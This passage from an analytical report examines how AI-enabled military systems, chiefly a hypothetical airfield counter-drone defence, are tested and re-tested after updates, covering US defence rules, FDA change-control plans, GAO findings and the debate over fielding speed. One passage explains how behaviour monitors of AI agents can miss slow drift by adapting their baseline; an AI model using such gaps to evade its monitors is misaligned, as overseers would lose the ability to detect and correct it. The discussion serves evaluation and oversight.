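| 1 | Real crews face friendly helicopters that the classifier has labelled "drone" | Simulator with the real console | 0 |
| 2 | Cut the sensors' shared power supply and check the backup | On the ground | 0 |
| 3 | Run the recommender on 200 varied raids with the real tracker | Simulator | 0 |
| 4 | Jam the radar, then let the attackers change their method | Test range | 12 |
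| 5 | Fly the interceptor after its repair | Test range | 20 |
| Throughout | Explore unfamiliar conditions | Simulator and test range | 8 |

The order in the table is a starting point. If the recommender does badly in the third test, the team may want to repair it before the interceptor and use some of the 20 raids to check the recommender instead.

The exploratory trials can also show whether the team has reserved enough of them. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of failures that were the only one of their kind by the total number of failures, which gives the approximate chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If the team has seen 24 failures and six were the only one of their kind, that chance is roughly 25%, as long as conditions stay similar. At that rate the list of known kinds of failure is still far from complete, and the team should move some raids from the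 ranked tests to exploration.

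## How long does a test result hold once a component changes?

The airfield team's 40 raids would test one exact configuration of the defence. If the supplier delivers a new camera classifier a month later, the team has to decide how much of the evidence still applies. Repeating everything would take another 40 raids, but retesting only the classifier would miss its effects on the parts it interacts with.

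### How a better classifier can make the defence worse

Suppose the recommender proposes engaging any object with a "drone" score of at least 0.80. Engineers chose that threshold for the old classifier, which labelled 92% of drones correctly and gave 90% of all drones a score of 0.80 or more. The new classifier labels 96% correctly but tends to give lower scores, so only 78% of drones reach 0.80. The recommender now proposes engaging 78% of drones instead of 90%, even though the classifier has improved and the recommender has not changed.

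Lowering the threshold to 0.65 might solve this. It might also let in more birds, so this second change needs its own test.

Operators have to adjust too. Suppose the old classifier mislabelled 50 objects in every 1,000, and operators caught 40 of those errors because they had learned that it confused gulls with drones. The new classifier mislabels only 30, but operators catch just 15 of them because the errors occur in unfamiliar situations. The number of errors that get through rises from 10 to 15, at least until operators learn the new pattern.

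### Choosing which tests to repeat

Change-impact analysis means working out what a change could affect before deciding what to retest. Engineers look for parts that receive the changed component's output, share its computer or power supply, or were tuned to its old behaviour. Regression testing then repeats tests that the system passed before, to see whether the change has broken anything. For the new classifier, the analysis might look like this:

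| Existing evidence | What could have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects drones at the required range | Nothing, unless it shares a computer with the classifier | A spot check |
| Classifier labels unseen images correctly | Everything | The whole test, plus a check of what the scores mean |
| Tracker puts labels on the right tracks | Labels may arrive later | Recorded raids, with the new classifier running |
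| Recommender ranks threats correctly | The scores have shifted | The 200 simulated raids |
| Operators reject bad proposals | The errors look different | Crew trials with the new classifier's own mistakes |
| Interceptor hits its assigned target | Nothing, if positions come from the radar | Nothing |

The team also needs fewer combinatorial tests. It can run the six tests from the table in the section on machine interactions with the new classifier in every test, leaving the other nine settings as they are. Any two of those nine appear in all four combinations of values, so the six tests cover the new classifier together with every pair of other settings. Covering every combination of values for any three settings from scratch would take 12 tests.

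The accuracy of the analysis depends on how well the team knows the links between parts. The team can check it with little effort by repeating a random sample of the tests that should be unaffected. If the change has broken 20 of 200 such tests, a sample of 20 has a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of them.

An average success rate can hide what an update has broken. Suppose the old version succeeded in 170 of 200 simulated raids and the new one succeeded in 174. The new version could have succeeded in 16 raids where the old one failed, but failed in 12 where the old one succeeded. Chance will change some results in both directions, but if nine of the 12 new failures occurred in rain, the team should check how the new classifier handles rain.

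Test data also become less informative with reuse. If developers keep adjusting a classifier until it passes on the same 1,000 images, passing is weak evidence that it will work on others. The CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* advises teams to save some data for later, and to automate model tests because developers retrain models increasingly often. The shared tools the CDAO was building at the time tested only models, so they would help with just one row of the table above.

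### Changes that nobody declares

Change-impact analysis starts when somebody announces a change. Richard and colleagues argue that this is too late for software agents, whose behaviour can change even when the model and software version stay the same.

One of their examples is an agent that maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. The officer who takes over inherits the agent's observations mixed with its earlier inferences, and can't tell which are which. Those inferences affect what the agent does next, but they didn't exist when it was tested. The configuration records still list the system as unchanged, so no rule requires a retest. Freezing the agent's memory would keep it as tested, but would also stop it from carrying the picture forward, which is its purpose.

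At the airfield, an agent that summarises tracks might see gulls near the north fence every morning for a month and come to discount anything from that direction. Testers can look for such effects by running the same raid several times, each with a different memory loaded, and once with none. They should also plant a false memory, correct it, and measure how long any agent keeps acting on the old version. Richard and colleagues report that corrections are often hard to keep consistent in current designs once information has spread between agents and sessions.

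An agent's surroundings can change too, for instance when it gains a tool or another agent joins the team. In another of the study's examples, an ally connects its own system to a coalition network, bringing different rules of engagement and a different chain of authorisation. The list of connected systems that testers certified is then out of date.

Suppliers can also alter a model that they host. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If contracts enforce this, suppliers should have to disclose updates they could otherwise make silently. The memorandum does much less to control changes to an agent's own memory, which happen through ordinary use.

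### Ways to keep evidence current

When testers cannot produce the evidence they need, Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which existing evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The airfield's results might lapse after 90 days, after 10,000 tracks, or when the unit moves to the coast. Such limits are simple and need no monitoring. But an agent can change on the second day, and 90 days is a guess until someone has measured how quickly such agents drift. An expiry date also does little good if commanders routinely extend it because they cannot do without the system.

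A second proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the system as certified, with its original model, settings and starting memory. The copy periodically replays a sample of live inputs, and testers compare its output with the fielded system's. They first need to know how much two runs of the frozen copy differ. Suppose those runs disagree about the top threat in 8% of 500 cases, while the frozen copy and the fielded system disagree in 12%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 30, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove drift.

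Even a clear difference does not show which version is better, since the fielded system may have learned something useful. The comparison can also miss a serious problem, such as a new enemy drone that both versions label as a bird.

For teams of agents, the study recommends reopening the assurance of the whole team whenever its membership or structure changes. Testing only the new agent is insufficient because, as it quotes Reid and colleagues, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The reasoning is sound, but the rule could require frequent reviews. A team of ten agents, each updated once a month on a different day, would need 120 reviews a year, or one every three days. Agents that create their own helpers could change the team several times in one mission. A programme would probably have to approve a fixed set of helper types in advance and reopen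 the assurance only when an agent creates a helper of another type.

Richard and colleagues also describe re-accreditation triggered by measured behaviour, whether or not anyone has declared a change. The idea is modelled on aviation and nuclear power. Its main weakness is that the trigger thresholds are unvalidated. Monitors can detect that an agent's behaviour has changed, but setting a useful threshold also requires knowing how much it can change before missions start to fail.

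Suppose the airfield runs 50 practice raids a month and calls for re-accreditation if the defence fails in 11 or more. If the defence still succeeds 90% of the time, this threshold will cause a false alarm in about 1% of months. If its success rate has fallen to 80%, the threshold will detect the decline in only 42% of months, so detection will take more than two months on average. Lowering the threshold to eight failures raises the chance of detection to 81% a month, but causes one or two false alarms a year.

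In real operations there may be no reliable count of failures, because nobody finds out what every ignored object was. Monitors have to rely on indirect signs, such as which tools an agent uses. Some compare recent behaviour with a baseline that adapts over time, so a slow enough decline could shift the baseline and never raise an alarm. An enemy who knew the trigger might provoke odd behaviour to get the system withdrawn.

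### Medical devices with permission to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change consistent with an approved plan. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their impact.

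In a January 2025 webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, FDA officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for speed as long as its accuracy stays above preset levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and just as accurate can go into use without another review. Using the system with a new dose of its imaging drug is outside the plan and needs a new submission.

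The officials also recommended a table that links each planned change to its tests. The airfield's version might begin like this:

| Planned change | Tests to repeat | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the classifier on new images from the same camera | Reserved images; 1,100 simulated raids | Success no more than five points below the original version |
| Move the classifier to a faster computer | Recorded raids at full speed | Every label arrives within one second |
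| Adjust the recommender's threshold | Simulated raids; a crew trial | No more proposals to engage friendly aircraft |

The comparison with the original version matters because, if each update only had to come within two points of the previous one, ten updates could lower the success rate by 20 points without breaking the rule. The FDA's impact assessment compares each changed version with the unchanged device. It also covers how the changes affect one another and the device's other software and hardware, which is very close to change-impact analysis. Telling users what has changed, as the FDA recommends, would also help the airfield's operators, who need to know when their experience of the old classifier no longer applies.

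Other features of the scheme would be harder to copy. The FDA advises manufacturers to limit a plan to a few specific changes that they can verify. Retraining a classifier fits that description, but replacing a language model with its successor does not, because nobody can list in advance how the new one will behave. The FDA itself has open questions about generative AI. Guerrieri (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled (GenAI) Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, asks how specific a plan for it can be and what limits automatic updates would need.

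Enforcement also differs. Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, since replaced, the FDA could seize a device or seek an injunction if the manufacturer departed from an approved plan. A military programme would need someone with similar power to withdraw a system, even when its commander wants to keep it. The airfield also has several suppliers, so someone would have to be responsible for a plan covering the whole defence.

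### What testers could do in 30 days

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants to replace models much faster than this. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 told the CDAO to agree a schedule with vendors that would let it deploy the newest models "within 30 days of public release", and made that ability a primary criterion for future model purchases (Department of War, 2026). Read literally, the strategy requires the department to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days, but does not order every system to switch. War on the Rocks describes it as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days. It also attributes a similar mandate to the June memorandum, but the memorandum's public text contains no such deadline.

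The requirement covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. At the airfield, it would probably apply to an agent that summarises tracks or drafts plans, but not to a specialised camera classifier.

Elsewhere in the strategy, the department promises to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the department sees testing itself as an obstacle.

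If the simulator, test data and crews were ready beforehand, an airfield team could do a fair amount in 30 days:

| Retest | Time needed | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Message formats, delays and injected faults | Days | Yes |
| 2,180 simulated raids to compare two versions | Under four hours, running 100 at once | Yes |
| 1,475 proposals shared among 20 operators | About four minutes each for quick decisions, or 25 hours each for plans that take 20 minutes to review | Yes, if the operators are free |
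| 40 live raids | Four days of flying, plus preparation | Only with a range already booked |
| Whether operators become careless after a long run of good advice | Weeks or months | Probably not |
| How an agent's memory affects it over a three-month deployment | Three months | Only in simulation |
| Live evidence that a failure affects fewer than one raid in 1,000 | About 3,000 raids without that failure, or 300 days at ten a day | No |

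The time available for testing is counted from public release, so early access from vendors would give testers more. Security approval may take longer than the tests. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer, and War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation can take up to 18 months. Courtney proposes matching the process to the risk, with 72 hours for office chatbots, 15 days for tools such as logistics aids that another service has already certified, and a full assurance case for targeting and weapons. That seems sensible, although a planning agent could start as a logistics aid and gradually come to influence targeting.

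There is a reasonable case for speed. The department argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". If a new model would raise the share of drones stopped from 80% to 85%, five more drones in every 100 get through during each month of delay. The strategy also requires modular designs with documented interfaces, which would make change-impact analysis easier. But two models can accept the same messages and respond to them very differently. And if many systems adopt the same new model in the same month, a fault in that model reaches all of them.

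The airfield could use the 30 days for the quick tests, then run the new model alongside the old one and record its proposals without showing them to operators. The old model would stay in use until the slower tests were complete. But if a new model comes out every three months and the slower tests take four months, each set of results will arrive after the next release. The team might then do better to skip some releases and finish testing the ones it adopts.

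## How much integrated testing do defence programmes do?

The airfield team in the example could use its 30 days well because it had a simulator, stored test data and crews with time to spare. Outsiders can't easily tell how many real programmes have these. American rules call for testing the whole system, in places quite firmly, but they don't cover some of the newest kinds of AI. There is little public evidence of what programmes do in practice, and in 2025 the Pentagon roughly halved the staff of the office that checks their testing.

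### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic developmental and operational testing for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever acquisition route the programme uses. It also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Its definition of failure lists faulty human-machine interaction, degraded communications, jamming and decoys among the possible causes, so a test team that follows it has to consider the crew and the data links as well as the weapon.

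The department also applies the directive to later changes. If an update gives a weapon a new operating state, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can require extra tests of that state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the director may require a new operational test of the whole system. For example, if engineers gave the airfield's defence an automatic mode for raids too large for one operator, they would need to test the switch into that mode as well as the mode itself, because the defence might enter it at the wrong moment.

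The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The airfield's defence would not need this approval because its operator picks each target, which makes it semi-autonomous even though a model ranks the threats. It probably wouldn't need approval even if it fired by itself under an operator's supervision. The department exempts supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people.

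Patriot worked much the same way in 2003. The exemption makes sense if the operator can actually stop a wrong engagement, but the directive's definition requires only that designers give operators the ability to intervene. The Patriot crews nominally had that ability. Exempt weapons must still be tested, but no panel of senior officials has to confirm that the testing was done. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need, though the waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing.

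DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, is more direct about integration. Operational testing "may include" tests of a model by itself, but it must test the model inside the system, including its interaction with other components, the human-machine team and the system as a whole. Where a system has several models, the test strategy must consider each one and their combined outcomes. This goes further than the CDAO's one-line definition of systems integration, which centres on a single model. On a fair reading, the manual would require the airfield to show two classifiers the same images and count the errors they share.

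Topics in the manual's section on people include whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Testers have to evaluate the consequences of errors and use a mix of live and simulated elements to explore degraded states safely. They also have to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

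| | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions between AI systems | Indirectly, through emergent behaviour | Yes, including the combined outcomes of several models |
| People and AI as a team | Clear controls, training and operators' judgement | Yes, including reactions to unexpected behaviour |
| Failure of one part | A broad definition of failure, and a duty to reduce its probability and consequences | Consequences of errors, degraded states and safer modes |
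| What it leaves out | Unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and anything that is not a weapon system | Generative AI and reinforcement learning |

Neither document sets a number of trials or a pass mark. The manual leaves each test organisation to define what counts as adequate, and most of its examples concern how well the test data match the real environment. That flexibility is reasonable, since a logistics tool and an interceptor need different amounts of evidence. But judged by the rules alone, a programme could arguably comply after a handful of easy trials with the parts connected.

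The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, Britain's main rulebook for defence AI, in November 2024 to put into practice five principles it had adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity and understanding give testers a reason to study operators as well as machines, and reliability gives them a reason to examine what happens when a part fails. None of the principles specifically covers how one AI system affects another, so British testers have to look to more detailed guidance for that.

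### Systems that fall between the rules

The gaps in the table's last row overlap. An AI agent that reads intelligence reports and drafts a list of targets is generative AI, so the manual does not apply to it. It is not obviously a weapon system either, so the directive may not apply. The directive would arguably apply if the agent were built into a weapon, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions ranking targets and pointing them out to operators. The Department of Defense says it will extend the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature, and its February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers also postponed covering them.

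Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that it is unclear where such agents fall in the directive's categories. It also says that autonomy may come to reside mainly in a network of connected platforms, which would be hard to govern with a policy written for individual weapons. For testers, this focus on individual weapons is the directive's main weakness. The airfield's tracker could receive false tracks from a neighbouring unit and pass them on, even if both units complied fully with rules that treat each defence as a separate system.

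The Pentagon had a chance to fix this in June 2026, when the White House ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline passed in September, apparently without a public reissue, so the 2023 text is still the one to go by.

Agent Network is the obvious system to worry about here. When the Pentagon announced it in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, described an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, but if the agents run on language models, neither the manual nor the guidebook yet defines rigorous testing for them.

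An adequate integrated trial would run the agents together, with ordinary staff officers using them, and count how many planted errors end up in an order. Testers would have to repeat it if the staff's role changed. In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that envisages a shift from humans initiating actions to humans monitoring actions that AI initiates. People who monitor tend to lose track of the situation, so they would probably catch fewer errors than a trial under today's arrangement would suggest.

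### What the auditors found

In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Air Force's testing of AI was ad hoc. A team starting now has much more to work from, including the CDAO's framework, the operational test manual and the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebooks for AI-enabled systems and autonomous systems. Real crews have also used AI tools several times in the DASH experiments. Most of this material is guidance, though, so it only shows what testers ought to do.

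The best recent evidence on practice comes from a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review covers how the Pentagon applies its principles for "responsible AI", an approach meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. In February 2026 the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

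The answers were mixed:

- Six of the ten said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not.
- Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know.
- All ten had taken at least one step towards governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

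These counts come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

The four projects that reported no operational risks are more worrying than the six that found some, because a project that has looked for such risks ought to find some, unless the four were too new to have looked. The three "don't know" answers matter more for integrated testing. The manual requires a plan for monitoring changes that could call for new tests, and without monitoring a team can't tell when its old results have stopped applying. But the manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, so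 this requirement may not apply to every project in the review.

GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common any of this is. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put more weight on speed. The answers don't show how many of the ten teams had tested their whole system with its usual crew, which would be the most useful figure.

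The review has more detail on the people who are supposed to help those teams. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where the department's components compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with difficulties they faced in that period.

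That gap matters more for testing interactions than for testing single models, because a team can test its own classifier alone but needs help from the owners of the other parts to learn how its labels affect those parts. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing. By 22 October it had done neither, and CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a restructuring.

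An earlier GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), found that agencies including the Pentagon were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases of AI, and recommended that they start. So if one programme discovers that its tracker drops the classifier's confidence scores, the next programme will probably have to discover the same problem for itself.

### A smaller test office

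Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give itself and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. The services' test organisations run most trials. The director approves the test plans for major programmes, judges the results and reports on them. Under the manual, the director also decides whether a programme on the office's oversight list may depart from the required procedures for testing AI.

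In a memorandum of 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions there, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The argument has some merit, because every major programme already has testers in its own service, and a second layer of reviewers takes time and may repeat their work.

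The cut leaves fewer people who can notice that a trial was too easy or insist that a programme repeat it, though each service can still run good trials. The loss is probably greatest for systems of systems. Each service's testers answer for its own equipment, but some of Patriot's weak data links in 2003 ran between services. With about half its former staff, the director's office has to follow fewer programmes or look at each one less closely, and an interaction between two services' systems is easy to leave for later.

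### The evaluation harness

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a tool that could run tests close to the team tests described earlier. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, wanted an evaluation harness that could test any contractor's AI in a standard way. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reports that the harness should compare "human-only, AI-only, and human-AI team scenarios" and let experts assess the users' workload and the mission's result. It should also simulate stress and failing networks repeatably, and automatically attack the AI to see whether an enemy could hijack or confuse it.

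The specification is good because it combines the three-way comparison with a form of fault injection. The request suggests that the two organisations had no shared tool of this kind in early 2026, though individual programmes may have built their own.

The harness must give no systematic advantage to any vendor or design, so it has to test every model in the same setup. That limits its use for integrated testing. In the MASEval experiments, changing the software around a model changed its score almost as much as changing the model did. A recommender could therefore score highest in the standard harness and then do badly with the airfield's own tracker and console. The harness could help the Pentagon choose which recommender to buy, but the airfield's team would still have to test that recommender in the airfield's own system.

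### The case for speed

People who want faster fielding argue that waiting does harm. Hegseth complained in January that the Pentagon works in "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Suppose that ten drones attack the airfield every month and it has no other defence. A system that is ready now would stop 75% of them, and six months of trials would raise this to 85%. Waiting would let all 60 drones through during the trials, while fielding the system now would let through 15. The better version would then stop one extra drone a month, so it would need 45 months to make up for the delay, even if nobody improved the early version in the meantime.

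They can also argue that using a system reveals faults sooner than testing it does. A failure that affects one raid in 100 has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in 40 live test raids. If ten bases each face 30 raids a month, it has about a 95% chance of appearing within the first month. Real attackers also try things that no test planner thought of.

Testing can be slow without being integrated. If the Army, Navy and Air Force each review the safety of the same interceptor, the three reviews still don't show whether it works with the airfield's tracker. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 restricts this kind of duplication. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must use test results that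 another service has already accepted, and grant interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November.

Much of this would help the airfield. Interim approval is close to the gradual extension of authority that Porter and colleagues recommend, provided that someone monitors the system and can withdraw the approval. The memorandum's standard for success is also sensible, since a delivered system counts only if operators have the training and permission to use it safely. The danger is that people may not treat an important change as material. A camera classifier that was cleared at a desert base, where it was paired with a different tracker, is in one sense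 the same component at the airfield. A commander in a hurry would be tempted to treat it as the same, and the memorandum requires approvers to use existing clearances for components as well as for whole configurations.

Delaying deployment for testing is also easier to justify when the possible failure is a wrongful engagement. At the rate in the earlier example, 4.5 wrongful hits per 1,000 friendly helicopter flights, the defence at an airfield with 200 such flights a month would shoot down nearly one helicopter a month. The unit would presumably switch the defence off after the first, losing its protection as well as the crew. Learning from use would not make up for that, and a few weeks of simulator trials with real crews would have had a good chance of exposing the problem.

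### The case for large, independent trials

The opposing view is that interaction failures stay hidden until someone tests the real parts together, with a normal crew and in realistic conditions. A test of one part would miss the problems caused by a tired operator or by a dozen boats idling in each other's way. Small trials with the developers' own staff leave out both, so a programme can produce years of good results that reveal little about the assembled system.

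Independent testing matters because whoever plans a trial decides how hard it is. A company demonstrating its product can choose the weather, prepare the data and stop recording results after a success. The best tool in DASH-3 did well partly on spreadsheets and text that its maker had reworked for it. This was not dishonest, but an evaluator with no stake in the outcome would also have tested it on the data as staff normally find them. Independent testers can also report a bad result without endangering their own programme.

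The newest American organisations may weaken that separation. In September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that the Pentagon would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also promised not to declare systems ready on paper. This commits them to testing with the people who will fight, and an exercise usually combines more parts than a laboratory test.

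But each of these tests can miss problems. A competition shows which entrant did best on the day, but even that entrant may be poor. An exercise will miss rare failures unless someone deliberately introduces them. Combat rarely yields a reliable count of failures, so a defence that often labels drones as birds may look better than it is.

According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one joint task force will probably handle operational testing, training and deployment together. The article also describes a Senate proposal for a robotics command with its own authority to run operational tests. This is not unusual, since the services have long had their own test agencies. It matters more whether the testers report to someone other than the officers whose success depends on fielding the system. If they don't, the director's office,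 which now has half its former staff, would have to provide independent scrutiny.

### Which evidence supports which side

The two sides disagree about which tests must come before a system is used and who can block its use. They disagree less than their slogans suggest, since neither recommends fielding a system with no tests or waiting for perfect ones.

The Patriot case supports parts of both arguments. Probably only a realistic trial could have shown whether an ordinary crew would catch the system's errors. But the Army already had evidence of both technical faults before the war, so more testing would have helped only if someone could have insisted on the repairs.

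A cheap test at the quay could probably have revealed the June fault in the 2025 drone-boat trials, which is evidence against the claim that these failures appear only in large trials. The fault nearly killed a captain, which is a reason not to rely on early use to find faults. This suggests that programmes should run cheap joint tests first, then use large trials to look for the remaining problems, especially in how crews behave.

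There isn't enough evidence for the benefits of speed. Delay does harm in any war, but no public figures compare the lives that a particular American system saved by arriving early with the harm done by faults that testing would have caught. The case for independent testing rests mostly on accidents, so it leaves out cases where nothing went wrong. Accidents show that interaction failures can be deadly, but not how many such failures independent trials prevent or how much time the trials add.

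A better comparison would need a record of every serious fault that users found after fielding and the cheapest earlier test that could have found it. Lengthy live trials would be hard to defend if most of those faults could have been found in a simulator. If most appeared only with real crews and several connected systems, the cuts to the test office would look like a serious mistake. The Pentagon probably holds much of the data needed, scattered among programmes.

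### How far secrecy limits any judgement

Some of those records have to stay secret. An enemy who learned that the airfield's classifier fails on drones seen from below at dusk would attack from that angle at that time. But the Pentagon also withholds unclassified material. For example, it has not published the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, and NDTV notes that the latest public version dates from 2018. In 2026 the Pentagon also removed the operational test office's past reports from public view. Those reports were one of the few places where outsiders could read an official account of a weapon's faults and compare it with the manufacturer's claims.

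So the lack of public evidence for integrated testing is only weak evidence that programmes don't do it. From outside, a secret programme that tests its whole system every month looks the same as one that never has. The evidence that does become public could make testing look worse or better than it is. Boats that crash off California attract reporters, while faults that engineers find in a simulator and fix do not. But failures in classified systems may also never become public.

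GAO has access to more information than the public, but the survey in its October review relied on officials' answers about their own projects. An official who has never run the parts together may not know what such a trial would have found. Congress could ask each programme how many trials it ran with all the parts connected, whether ordinary crews took part, and how many of the faults it found are still unresolved. Congress could learn a good deal from the answers without exposing any weakness, and a programme's inability to answer would also be informative.
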